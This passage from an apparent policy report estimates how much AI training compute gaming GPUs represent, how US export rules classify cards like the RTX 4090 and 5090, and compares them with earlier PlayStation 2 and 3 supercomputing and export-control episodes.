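| All 24 GB cards, including the RTX 4090 | 2.32% | 2.8–4.5 million | at most 0.46–0.75 million |
| RTX 5090, late 2025 | under 1.2% | under 1.4–2.3 million | under 0.30–0.49 million |

At the high end, the 24 GB cards and the RTX 5090s total about 6.8 million, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With 16-bit arithmetic, the H100-equivalent figure doubles to about 2.5 million.

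These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The survey is voluntary, and its results swing with the number of Chinese participants. In February 2026 the RTX 5070's share jumped by 6.55 points to 9.42%, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages to reign supreme*. By November it had fallen to 3.68%. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* links the February result to a surge in users with Simplified Chinese settings. It also suggests that Steam may misread memory sizes, because the share of 16 GB cards fell by more than nine points in November without a matching change in the list of card models. The same error could affect the 24 GB figure.

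Applying Steam shares to desktop cards introduces another error. Many Steam PCs are laptops or have no separate card, which makes the true share among desktop cards higher than the survey's. Many desktop cards are in office machines that never run Steam, which has the opposite effect. The survey also misses gaming GPUs in server racks, which people already use for AI. The RTX 5090 has had another year of sales since late 2025. Peddie reports that sales of high-end cards rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026, even as prices climbed.

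### Gaming cards beside the world's AI chips

Counts of data-center chips are more reliable because NVIDIA reports its data-center revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* checks the result against figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Nobody outside NVIDIA can do the same for the RTX 4090, because the sales figures for gaming cards don't separate it from much cheaper models.

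High-end gaming cards may thus be about as numerous as NVIDIA's recent data-center chips were in late 2025, but their computing power is far smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. Both totals leave out gaming GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the unit compares peak 8-bit speeds, which gives the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 the same ratios to an H100 as 16-bit speeds do. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

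The stock has grown quickly since, tripling during 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A July 2026 New York Times article, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, cites Epoch AI for a total of about 20 million AI chips, expected to double roughly every nine months. At that rate, Cuofano's figure would grow to about 50 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. The high estimate for gaming cards, 1.2 million, would then be about 2.5% of the total, or 5% with 16-bit arithmetic.

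A few percent of the world's computing power, scattered over millions of homes, is negligible to a company racing to build the strongest model. But for a treaty that limits the size of training runs, the absolute amount of unmonitored computing power is what matters. If inspectors monitored every data-center chip, gaming GPUs would make up a large part of the remainder.

### How many cards a large run needs

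In the 96-card phase of Puro-2B, each RTX 5090 sustained 192 TFLOP/s. At that speed, one card would perform 1.66 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 60 times the compute used for Puro-2B, would take 603 such cards 100 days.

The table repeats the calculation for larger runs and slower cards. The RTX 4090 speed comes from Sun and colleagues' test of MEPipe on a model with 34 billion weights. The last column assumes RTX 5090s reach 29% of their peak, as the data-center chips that trained Apertus-70B did.

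| Training run, 100 days | RTX 5090s at 192 TFLOP/s | RTX 4090s at 101.5 TFLOP/s | RTX 5090s at 61 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 600 | 1,140 | 1,900 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,000 | 11,400 | 19,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000 | 114,000 | 190,000 |

The bottom row is a run about 16 times as large as Apertus-70B's.

The first two columns are lower bounds for a run of this length. Both speeds were measured on fewer than a hundred cards, and speed per card fell by a fifth when the Puro-2B cluster grew from 24 cards to 96. A cluster of 60,000 cards would be more than 600 times larger still. The counts also cover only one successful run and leave out spare cards, time lost to failures, and the experiments developers run beforehand.

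Memory is a bigger problem. With six operations per weight per token and 20 tokens per weight, 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with about 900 billion weights. At 12 bytes per weight, one copy would take 11 terabytes, not counting activations, and fill about 340 RTX 5090s. Training on ten times as much text per weight with the same compute would shrink the model to about 290 billion weights, but a copy would still fill about 110 cards.

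In the larger case, 60,000 cards would hold about 175 copies of the model, each spread over 340 cards. With Puro-2B's batch of 1,536 texts, each copy would get about nine texts per update, too few to keep its cards busy in an ordinary pipeline. The developers would need much larger batches, finer slicing or tensor parallelism, which gaming cards handle badly. Nobody has published a run showing how fast the cards would train under these conditions, so the 61 TFLOP/s column is a safer basis for planning than the 192 TFLOP/s column, though even the lower speed comes from servers with NVLink.

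A group that trained for 200 days instead of 100 would need half as many cards, but it would have to keep the cluster running, and probably hidden, for twice as long.

### What one buyer could gather

Most existing cards are in other people's computers, so the supply of new cards matters more to a buyer than the installed base. The survey share from late 2023, about a year after the RTX 4090's launch, implies that owners had bought roughly 0.7 to 1.2 million of them by then. If the RTX 5090 sells at a similar rate, 60,000 cards would be 5 to 8% of a year's sales, and 190,000 would be 16 to 26%.

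A large company or a state could afford 60,000 RTX 5090s. They would have cost $120 million at the launch price and would cost about $360 million at November 2026 prices, assuming the purchase did not push prices up further. They would draw 35 megawatts at their rated power.

Chip smuggling gives an idea of how many chips buyers can get when governments try to stop them. In a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade, and the chips went to many buyers. Still, gaming cards are sold openly in most countries, so a state that wanted 140,000 of them could probably get them. At Puro-2B's speed, that many RTX 5090s would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP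 in 43 days.

### The IAPS study of stockpiling

IAPS has made the most detailed public estimate of what a single determined buyer could collect. Its study of consumer GPUs dates from about 2024, when GPT-5 was still to come. It asks how many high-end gaming GPUs Chinese actors could stockpile by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible, and it combines simulations with interviews of experts in distributed computing. IAPS modeled three scenarios:

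- In the baseline, the stockpiler imports cards legally but holds back enough to avoid provoking stricter export controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip-making largely worked and export policy on gaming cards did not change much.
- In the massive-investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably lead the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, to step in. It serves as an upper bound.
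- In the improved-enforcement scenario, legal access shrinks and the stockpiler also has to rely on smuggling.

The result was a stockpile of hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards accumulated over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly a factor of three.

IAPS judged that such a stockpile could be used to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and could within five years supply the computing power that IAPS expected GPT-5 to need. But it would not let China keep up with the leading developers, and it would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from AI chips made in China. IAPS therefore thought the decision to stockpile would depend mainly on China's own chips. If these became plentiful and had good software, gaming cards would be attractive only in the short term.

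### How the study's assumptions have held up

IAPS thought the engineering problems of gaming clusters could be managed with substantial effort. Puro-2B and MEPipe support that view for clusters of up to 96 cards, but they don't show whether thousands of cards could work together, as using a stockpile would require.

The speed gap between data-center chips and gaming cards has probably grown faster than IAPS expected. It forecast that the gap in training speed would widen only from threefold in 2025 to fivefold in 2035. An H100 from 2022 already has 4.7 times the peak speed of an RTX 5090 in 32-bit arithmetic, though only 2.4 times in 16-bit. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-center chips doubles every 1.44 years. At that rate, they would have become about three times as fast between the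 launches of the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, while the gaming card's peak speed rose by 27%. The gap in peak speed would have more than doubled in one gaming generation.

The price advantage has shrunk too. IAPS assumed that gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs. NVIDIA's chief executive has said the company earned $100 billion from its 4 million H100-generation chips, or about $25,000 each. An RTX 5090 at its launch price cost 8% of that and offered 2.6 times as much peak speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic. At $6,000, it costs 24% as much and offers about 12% less speed per dollar. Gaming cards still look cheap compared with rented H200s, but a stockpiler who can buy data-center chips now has little financial reason to choose gaming cards.

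Chinese buyers may be able to get data-centre GPUs instead of gaming cards. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for exports of H200s, and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the new rule would allow the sale of about 890,000 H200s or their equivalents. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the limit at up to one million. In peak 32-bit speed, 890,000 H200s equal about 4.2 million RTX 5090s, probably more than NVIDIA had sold worldwide by late 2025. Each sale needs a licence, so actual sales may be lower, but even a fraction of the limit would weaken the case for stockpiling gaming cards. Smuggling weakens it too, since 140,000 H100s would match about 660,000 RTX 5090s.

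The hardest assumption to judge is that China's own chips would be about as fast as high-end gaming GPUs, as IAPS expected. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith credited US export controls with helping to keep China behind and said that the Ascend 950PR, the newest chip from the Chinese company Huawei, was still behind the H100. That is consistent with IAPS's expectation, because an RTX 5090 has less than half an H100's speed by either measure, so a chip could be slower than an H100 and still match a gaming GPU.

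Supply may be the weaker point. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. If Chinese factories produce less than IAPS forecast, the same gaming cards would amount to more than a fifth of domestic output, and there would be more reason to collect them.

Cuofano puts the world's tracked AI computing power at 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024, around the time of the IAPS study. A stockpile of a million RTX 5090s, or 210,000 H100-equivalents, would have been about 8% of that total, but 1% of the total at the end of 2025. Running at 29% of their peak, a million RTX 5090s could still perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, about 80 times the computation used for Apertus-70B, if someone found a way to make them work on one model.

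## How export law tells gaming GPUs from AI chips

The number of gaming GPUs a Chinese buyer can legally import depends on how the US government classifies them. American export controls restrict sales of AI chips to China but were never meant to cover ordinary gaming PCs. BIS, the export-control agency, distinguishes gaming GPUs from AI chips partly by speed and partly by how the maker designs and markets them.

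### The test in the October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A year later, it replaced its original criteria with those in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new criteria cover exports to China and to a longer list of countries through which chips might reach China.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each input number. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise match a restricted chip with several smaller ones.

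BIS is more lenient with products that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", as the table shows for exports to China.

| TPP and performance density | Data-center chips | Gaming GPUs and other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | license | notice to BIS |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,799, density of 5.92 or more | license | outside the control |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,799 with density of 1.6 to 5.91, or TPP of 1,600 to 2,399 with density of 3.2 to 5.91 | notice to BIS | outside the control |
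| Anything lower | outside the control | outside the control |

The notice procedure is a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. The exception does not cover military users or lift the separate restrictions on blacklisted companies.

On paper, companies can still export cards as fast as the RTX 4090 or faster to China if they notify the U.S. government and it does not object. News reports often call this a ban. *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes these cards as barred from export to China since November 2023. NVIDIA evidently did not want to depend on the government's permission, because it designed slower cards for China that need no notice.

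### Why the RTX 4090 crossed the line

The RTX 4090 peaks at 330.3 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so its TPP is 330.3 × 16 = 5,285. The RTX 4090 D, which NVIDIA released for China at the end of 2023, has the same maximum clock speed but 14,592 processor cores instead of 16,384. Its peak is therefore about 294 TFLOP/s and its TPP about 4,707, which is 2% under the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Status for export to China under the October 2023 test |
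|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | license |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | license |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | notice |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | notice |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | outside the control |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | outside the control |

The densities are based on chip areas of 814 square millimeters for the H100, 826 for the A100, 750 for the RTX 5090 and 609 for the RTX 4090. The two China versions use the same silicon as the cards they replace. Both have a density above 5.92, so either would need a license if NVIDIA marketed it for data centers.

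A gaming card's TPP depends on which of its two peak speeds counts. BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, excluding sparsity. It counts the bits of the numbers being multiplied but ignores the width of the running sum, so gaming GPUs get the higher figure, which assumes 16-bit sums. With the 32-bit sums that training normally uses, the RTX 4090's TPP would be 2,643 and the RTX 5090's 3,352, both below the 4,800 threshold. The A100's would still be 4,992. Judged by 32-bit sums, BIS's method overstates how useful gaming cards are for training compared with data-center chips.

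The marketing criterion works in the opposite direction. On a chip the size of the RTX 5090's, a data-center product has to stay below a TPP of 2,400 to avoid the control, because its density reaches 3.2 at that point. A gaming product can go up to 4,800, so selling the same chip as a gaming card doubles the TPP that NVIDIA can export freely under this test.

### The cards NVIDIA made for China

The 4090 D is 11% slower at arithmetic than the RTX 4090 but has the same memory (24 GB), memory bandwidth and PCIe link. Someone training a model would need about 12% more cards to match the 4090's peak speed, so the restriction was mild.

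The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025. It kept all of the RTX 5090's processor cores, its 32 GB of memory and its gaming speed. NVIDIA reduced only the AI arithmetic speed, from an advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second to 2,375 trillion, both assuming 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Without sparsity, the 5090 D's figure is 1,188 trillion, and multiplying that by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750.

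The effect on training is less clear. If NVIDIA slowed all matrix arithmetic by the same proportion, the card would run 32-bit arithmetic at about 148 TFLOP/s instead of 210, and a buyer would need 41% more cards to reach the same total speed. If the limit applies only to 16-bit arithmetic, training could run at nearly full speed.

In April 2025 the US government reportedly began requiring export licenses for chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, a limit that the RTX 5090 D exceeded. That August NVIDIA replaced it with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 GB of memory and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth instead of 1,792. In *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, the Russian reviewer Воробьев (2026) found the V2 only about 5% slower than an RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions, and wrote that its limits show mainly in AI work.

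For training, the V2's smaller memory matters more than its lower bandwidth. Holding one copy of a model takes a third more V2s than RTX 5090s. But the V2 has at least as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the RTX 4090, which reached 70% of its peak in Sun and colleagues' tests. The V2 is roughly an RTX 4090 with faster memory and a faster link.

NVIDIA took the same approach with a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000D, reportedly cutting its bandwidth to 1,398 GB/s, just below the 2025 limit, and its memory from 96 GB to 84 GB. At 12 bytes per weight, the card can hold 7 billion weights, compared with 2 billion on the V2. Chinese companies planned to put these cards in servers. According to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), several had indicated that they would order tens of thousands and had begun testing them with NVIDIA's server suppliers.

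### Where the cards stand in late 2026

China has restricted some cards that US rules allow. In September 2025 its internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the RTX PRO 6000D and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

China then stopped granting import permits for the 5090 D V2 on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which adds that Chinese AI buyers had been using the card because they could not get H200s. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* attributes the news to the Financial Times, which cited a customs document and two informed people. Peddie notes in *Second best not good enough, says China* that the measure covers only this model.

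The Chinese card maker Colorful disputed the story. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports the company's June statement that China had made no such decision and that Colorful was still making and selling the card. Colorful may have been using stock already in the country, in which case both accounts would be true. Global Trade Alert's database entry *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) lists the restriction as in force, with no end date. The safest reading is that new V2 imports are blocked or uncertain while existing cards remain on sale.

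China seems to have softened its stance on workstation cards. ChinaTechNews' *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) covers a September report that the technology ministry intended to approve purchases of the new RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card with 84 GB of memory. Reuters could not verify the report.

By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*. The companies wanted the most powerful NVIDIA product they could legally get. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reported that NVIDIA could supply only about 1% of the $70 billion ordered, or about 60,000 cards at the October list price of nearly $12,000.

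The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has amended the 2023 criteria several times but still measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200 exports to China possible by allowing BIS to review licenses case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter may ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as it has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

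The RTX 5090 is far below both ceilings, so an exporter could in principle apply for a license. But the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States. For shipments from other countries, BIS still starts from a presumption of denial. NVIDIA's partners assemble most gaming cards in Asia, so they would have to send those cards through the United States to qualify.

### Cases that strain the definition

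The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100, yet exporting an A100 to China requires a license and exporting an RTX 4090 requires only a notice. The lighter treatment makes some sense, because it takes two RTX 4090s to match one A100 in training, but the law bases it on how the chips are marketed rather than on training speed.

The legal distinction works less well for the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a data-center card that NVIDIA builds from the same chip design. An RTX 4090 fitted with a server cooler and the L40S's 48 GB of memory becomes very similar to an L40S. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that already modify banned GPUs by hand.

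Read literally, the rule makes the converted card a data-center product, because somebody has redesigned it for servers. Selling it within China would then fall outside the license exception. The effect would be even larger for a converted RTX 4090 D, which would go from being outside the control to needing a license, although its TPP would not have changed. In practice, BIS classifies cards when they are exported and has little power over a workshop in China that rebuilds them afterwards.

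Adding memory does not change a card's TPP either, and the 2023 thresholds do not limit memory size. A 24 GB card converted to 48 GB would therefore keep the same score, although it could hold twice as many weights.

Anyone in the United States can buy an RTX 5090 without a license, because a sale within the country is not an export. But whoever sends the card to a restricted destination needs a license, even if they first take it to an unrestricted country and ship it from there. The shop that sold the card has no part in that shipment and may never learn of it.

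### NVIDIA's ban on data-center use

The driver license that bars gaming cards from data centers is NVIDIA's own rule, separate from export law. NVIDIA added the clause around the end of 2017 and said then that it did not intend to stop research projects below data-center scale. That may explain why universities publish openly about their gaming clusters.

The clause is a private contract, so only NVIDIA can enforce it, and a breach is not an export offense. It therefore does little to stop a company willing to ignore it or a state that NVIDIA cannot sue. But the clause does give NVIDIA evidence that it does not market these cards for data centers, which is the criterion BIS uses.

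IAPS suggests that GPU makers void the warranties of gaming cards they suspect are running in data centers in countries of concern, and refuse the owners customer support and software updates. These measures would raise costs for a commercial operator but would probably not stop one with skilled engineers.

### A marketing test or a technical one

BIS says it added the marketing test so that the control would not cover more and more ordinary gaming cards as they became faster. Without the test, the mid-range RTX 4070 would need a license for export to China, as an H100 does. Its TPP is only about 1,870, but its chip is small, so its performance density is about 6.3. Japan had a similar problem in 2000, when its technical thresholds covered the PlayStation 2.

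IAPS recommends keeping the marketing test for now. It argues that chip designers could get around almost any technical definition and that nobody has proposed a good enough one. NVIDIA's China cards, the 4090 D and 5090 D, support this argument because both are within 2% of the TPP limit. But the current test has the same weakness, because it also contains numerical thresholds.

The objection to the marketing test is that the seller controls the label. A card's name and advertising do not affect how well it trains a model, and buyers can ignore both. A card's label can differ greatly from its use, as when three internet companies sought millions of RTX PRO 5500 "workstation" cards. These orders came after the IAPS study and strengthen the case for replacing the test.

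A technical test would have to measure what training needs, including memory, link speed and arithmetic with 32-bit sums. In 2023 BIS asked for comments on a version that would exempt a group of up to 256 AI chips if the hardware limited the group's outside traffic to 1 GB/s. Each chip would carry tamperproof cryptographic keys to identify the others in its group.

Such a limit would severely slow ordinary data parallelism between groups. Even a single card sending at 1 GB/s would need 50 seconds per cycle to combine the gradients of the 13-billion-weight Llama. The limit would slow methods such as DiLoCo much less, because they synchronize only once in hundreds of cycles.

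A group of 256 H100s is also powerful by itself. At the speed achieved by the chips that trained Apertus-70B, it would perform about 6 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, more than were used to train Covenant-72B. The limit would also have to be built into the hardware, since the Puro-2B group removed NVIDIA's software restrictions on data transfer.

IAPS also describes a middle option that keeps the marketing label but makes the license exception harder to get. BIS would deny the exception to blacklisted companies and for any future gaming GPU that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. It would also require exporters to check their customers more carefully. This option needs no new definition, but officials would have to judge each card, and it would not affect cards below a TPP of 4,800, which need no exception.

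### Identity checks for RTX 5090 buyers

In autumn 2026 Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops, began to screen its customers. According to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, the story started with a Reddit post by a user called Krothic, who had bought a ready-built PC with an RTX 5090 there. The store manager had said that the sale required a signed declaration. Morales (2026) reported the story on 2 October in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*.

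凤凰网 gives the most detail. It reproduced the form and placed the purchase in Tustin, California. Buyers enter their legal name, address, phone number and email address, and show government photo ID. If someone else will use the product, the buyer must name that person and state where it will be installed and what it is for. Micro Center refuses to sell to anyone who intends to export the product, resell it or let it leave the country, whatever the destination.

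Micro Center's form for RTX 5090 buyers is stricter than the law. BIS's chip control does not require a license for exports to most US allies or prohibit resale within the United States. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) describes the form as following federal guidance on preventing diversion, but not as a federal requirement. Micro Center had not explained its reasons by 3 October, according to 凤凰网. The timing fits a wider crackdown. In the same week, Connor's *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (2026) covered an alleged $300 million smuggling scheme involving both cards.

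The public evidence for the policy comes mainly from one customer's form, and it is unclear how many Micro Center stores use it. Another customer reported filling in a longer form at a different retailer the previous summer.

The declaration form does not record the card's serial number, so if police found an RTX 5090 in a Chinese server, they could not identify the buyer from the form alone. The form could still deter casual resellers, and it would help prosecutors show that a buyer knew about the export restrictions.

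## Game consoles as an earlier case: PlayStation 2 and PlayStation 3

Like high-end gaming GPUs, Sony's PlayStation 2 and PlayStation 3 were dual-use consumer devices, meaning products sold to the public for everyday use that also have military or other strategic uses. Japan restricted exports of the PlayStation 2 in 2000, and in 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer out of PlayStation 3s. Both consoles did a lot of arithmetic for their price, but to put that to serious use, buyers also had to be able to program them, link many of them together and fit a useful problem into their memory.

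### Japan's export controls on the PlayStation 2

Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in the first month. According to Hong, writing for a game developers' website, the trade ministry first required Sony to get a special permit because of the console's encryption technology, then added restrictions in April because it believed that parts of the console could be adapted to weapons systems. The concern was missile guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, because some missiles carry a camera and the console could process high-quality images quickly.

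The PlayStation 2 was the first game console to come under Japan's foreign trade law, according to DVD Review's *Does the Cold War loom again*. Japan required a license to export more than $472 worth of goods with possible military uses. A PlayStation 2 cost $376, so a traveler could take one abroad without a license, but not two. Violators faced up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

Sony said the restrictions meant little more than extra paperwork, according to Widescreen Review. The ministry later simplified the procedure. The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*. The control was strictest for travellers carrying two consoles in their luggage and hardly affected the millions that Sony exported.

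### The report that Iraq was buying consoles

In December 2000 Farah (2000) reported on the news site WorldNetDaily that as many as 4,000 PlayStation 2s had gone from the United States to Iraq within two or three months. He cited a secret report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the US military's intelligence service. The Register's *Iraq buys 4000 PlayStation 2s in world conquest bid* (2000) treated the story as a joke, but the loophole it described was real. United Nations sanctions barred sales of computer hardware to Iraq but not of game consoles, as the legal news service Out-Law noted.

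Later reporting undercut the claim. *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations* (Dunne, 2000) reported that an informant had told US Customs that a group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of consoles from toy shops in Detroit. Investigators found that the group had failed to get any PlayStation 2s, which were scarce that Christmas, and had bought 1,400 original PlayStations instead. They could not confirm that any had reached Iraq. A Sony spokesperson called the reports groundless, according to *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* (Krebs, 2000).

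It was also unclear what Iraq could have done with the consoles. Huffman (2000), in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations*, quoted a games expert who said that nobody could link unmodified PlayStation 2s into a supercomputer. A defense consultant added that Iraq's Soviet-era missiles were too inaccurate for better computers to help. None of these accounts describes a PlayStation 2 found in Iraq, so the story is best treated as a rumor.

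### A cluster of 70 PlayStation 2s

Linking PlayStation 2 consoles became possible in 2002, when Sony released a kit for running Linux, a free operating system common on supercomputers. According to *Playing the Supercomputer Game*, from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, the kit gave programmers direct access to the parts of the processor that apply one calculation to many numbers at once. NCSA used the kit to connect 70 consoles over an Ethernet network.

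Markoff (2003) reported in The New York Times that the 70-console system cost a little over $50,000 and might reach half a trillion operations per second. That speed was close to the theoretical maximum, since he gave a peak of 6.5 billion operations per second for each console's chip, or 455 billion for all 70.

Each PlayStation 2 in the NCSA cluster had only 32 MB of memory, for a total of 2.2 GB. The researchers used the cluster to simulate quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, but other supercomputer experts said its limited memory and bandwidth ruled out broader uses. In The Verge's *The rise and fall of the PlayStation supercomputers* (2019), Craig Steffen, one of the builders, recalled two memory bugs that the team could not fix. The consoles became unstable after every run and had to be restarted. NCSA soon ended the project.

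### Why the PlayStation 3 suited some scientific work

The PlayStation 3 went on sale in late 2006 with a processor called Cell, which Sony had designed with Toshiba and IBM. In a Cell chip, one ordinary core directs eight simpler cores that do most of the arithmetic. Each of the eight has its own small, fast memory, and the programmer decides which data to move there and when. A core can therefore calculate with one block of data while the next one loads.

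Before the PlayStation 3's release, Berkeley Lab estimated that its Cell processor would be about eight times as fast as competing Intel and AMD processors on several common scientific calculations. The estimate relied on hand-tuned programs, a performance model and a simulator, so it was evidence only of the chip's potential. Researchers later got good results on real consoles. In *The CBE Hardware Accelerator for Numerical Relativity* (2009), a type of program used to simulate black holes achieved up to 97% of the theoretical maximum speedup.

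Most scientific programs need 64-bit arithmetic, but Cell's peak speed was 14 times lower at 64 bits than at 32. The RTX 5090 has a milder version of this problem, running at half speed with 32-bit sums.

The PlayStation 3 was also less capable than a server with the same chip. Sony disabled one of the eight simple cores and reserved another for its own software. Linux could use about 200 of the 256 MB of memory (Luley, Usmail and Barnell, 2011, *Energy Efficiency Evaluation and Benchmarking of AFRL's Condor High Performance Computer*). IBM's first Cell server had 512 MB per chip and a fast InfiniBand connection (Buttari, Dongarra and Kurzak, 2007, *Limitations of the PlayStation 3 for High Performance Cluster Computing*), while the PlayStation 3 had gigabit Ethernet. But the console was far cheaper. The Air Force later put the price of a server with two Cell chips at up to $8,000 and that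 of two consoles at about $600 (HotHardware, *Blunderingly, Sony Nukes PS3 Supercomputing*).

Universities were the first to build PlayStation 3 clusters. A cluster of eight consoles at North Carolina State University started running on 3 January 2007, according to NC State University's *Sony PS3 Cluster (IBM Cell BE)*. The same year Gaurav Khanna, an astrophysicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, started with eight consoles and expanded to 176. He studied black holes, a subject that attracts little funding. Adapting his programs to the console's Cell processor took him several months, and cleaning them up took several more.

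### The Air Force's Condor Cluster

The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, built a trial cluster of 336 PlayStation 3s in 2009. In January 2010 it awarded a $663,000 contract for about 1,700 more (Webster, 2010, *Air Force may suffer collateral damage from PS3 firmware update*), or about $390 per console. The full system, called the Condor Cluster, opened that December.

Published console counts and costs for Condor differ. The official announcement, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), gives 1,760 consoles and a cost of about $2 million. *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2013), written by the laboratory's engineers, gives 1,716 consoles, with 22 attached to each of 78 servers. Luley and colleagues, from the same laboratory, put the total cost at $2.5 million.

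Condor's advertised speed of 500 TFLOP/s was a theoretical peak for 32-bit arithmetic, and the consoles accounted for only 270 TFLOP/s of that. The other 230 came from the servers, which held 156 NVIDIA data-center GPUs.

Condor was about the 33rd largest supercomputer in the world according to *US Air Force connects 1,760 PlayStation 3's to build supercomputer* (2010), and the 35th or 36th fastest according to Graham's *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (2010). These ranks are doubtful. The standard ranking uses a machine's measured speed in solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Luley and colleagues could not run that test on all of Condor at once, so they tested single units and multiplied the results. This gave 41.7 TFLOP/s for the whole system, a twelfth of the advertised figure, with the consoles contributing about 9 TFLOP/s. Graham also reports that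 the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million, but that comparison seems to rest on the 32-bit peak too.

The laboratory chose tasks that suited the hardware, such as turning radar data into images of city-sized areas. Each console worked on its own patch of ground, and an image 5 kilometers across needed 1,664 consoles. Each console received 32 MB of data every 21 seconds, which used about 1% of its network connection. But Barnell and colleagues had to reduce the number of pixels and the amount of radar data per console to fit its memory.

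The cluster also read damaged text at 16 to 20 pages per second, with the consoles recognizing individual characters and the servers working out the words and sentences. In both tasks the consoles worked almost independently. Laboratory officials acknowledged that slow connections limited the programs the cluster could run efficiently, according to Route Fifty's *PlayStations power Air Force 'supercomputer'* (2010). The cluster would therefore have been poorly suited to training one large neural network across all its consoles.

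### Consoles in volunteers' homes

In March 2007, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, released a program that let PlayStation 3 owners donate their consoles' spare computing time, creating an early internet pool. The project's servers give each machine a separate piece of work, so the machines don't need to exchange data with one another as they would if they were training one model together.

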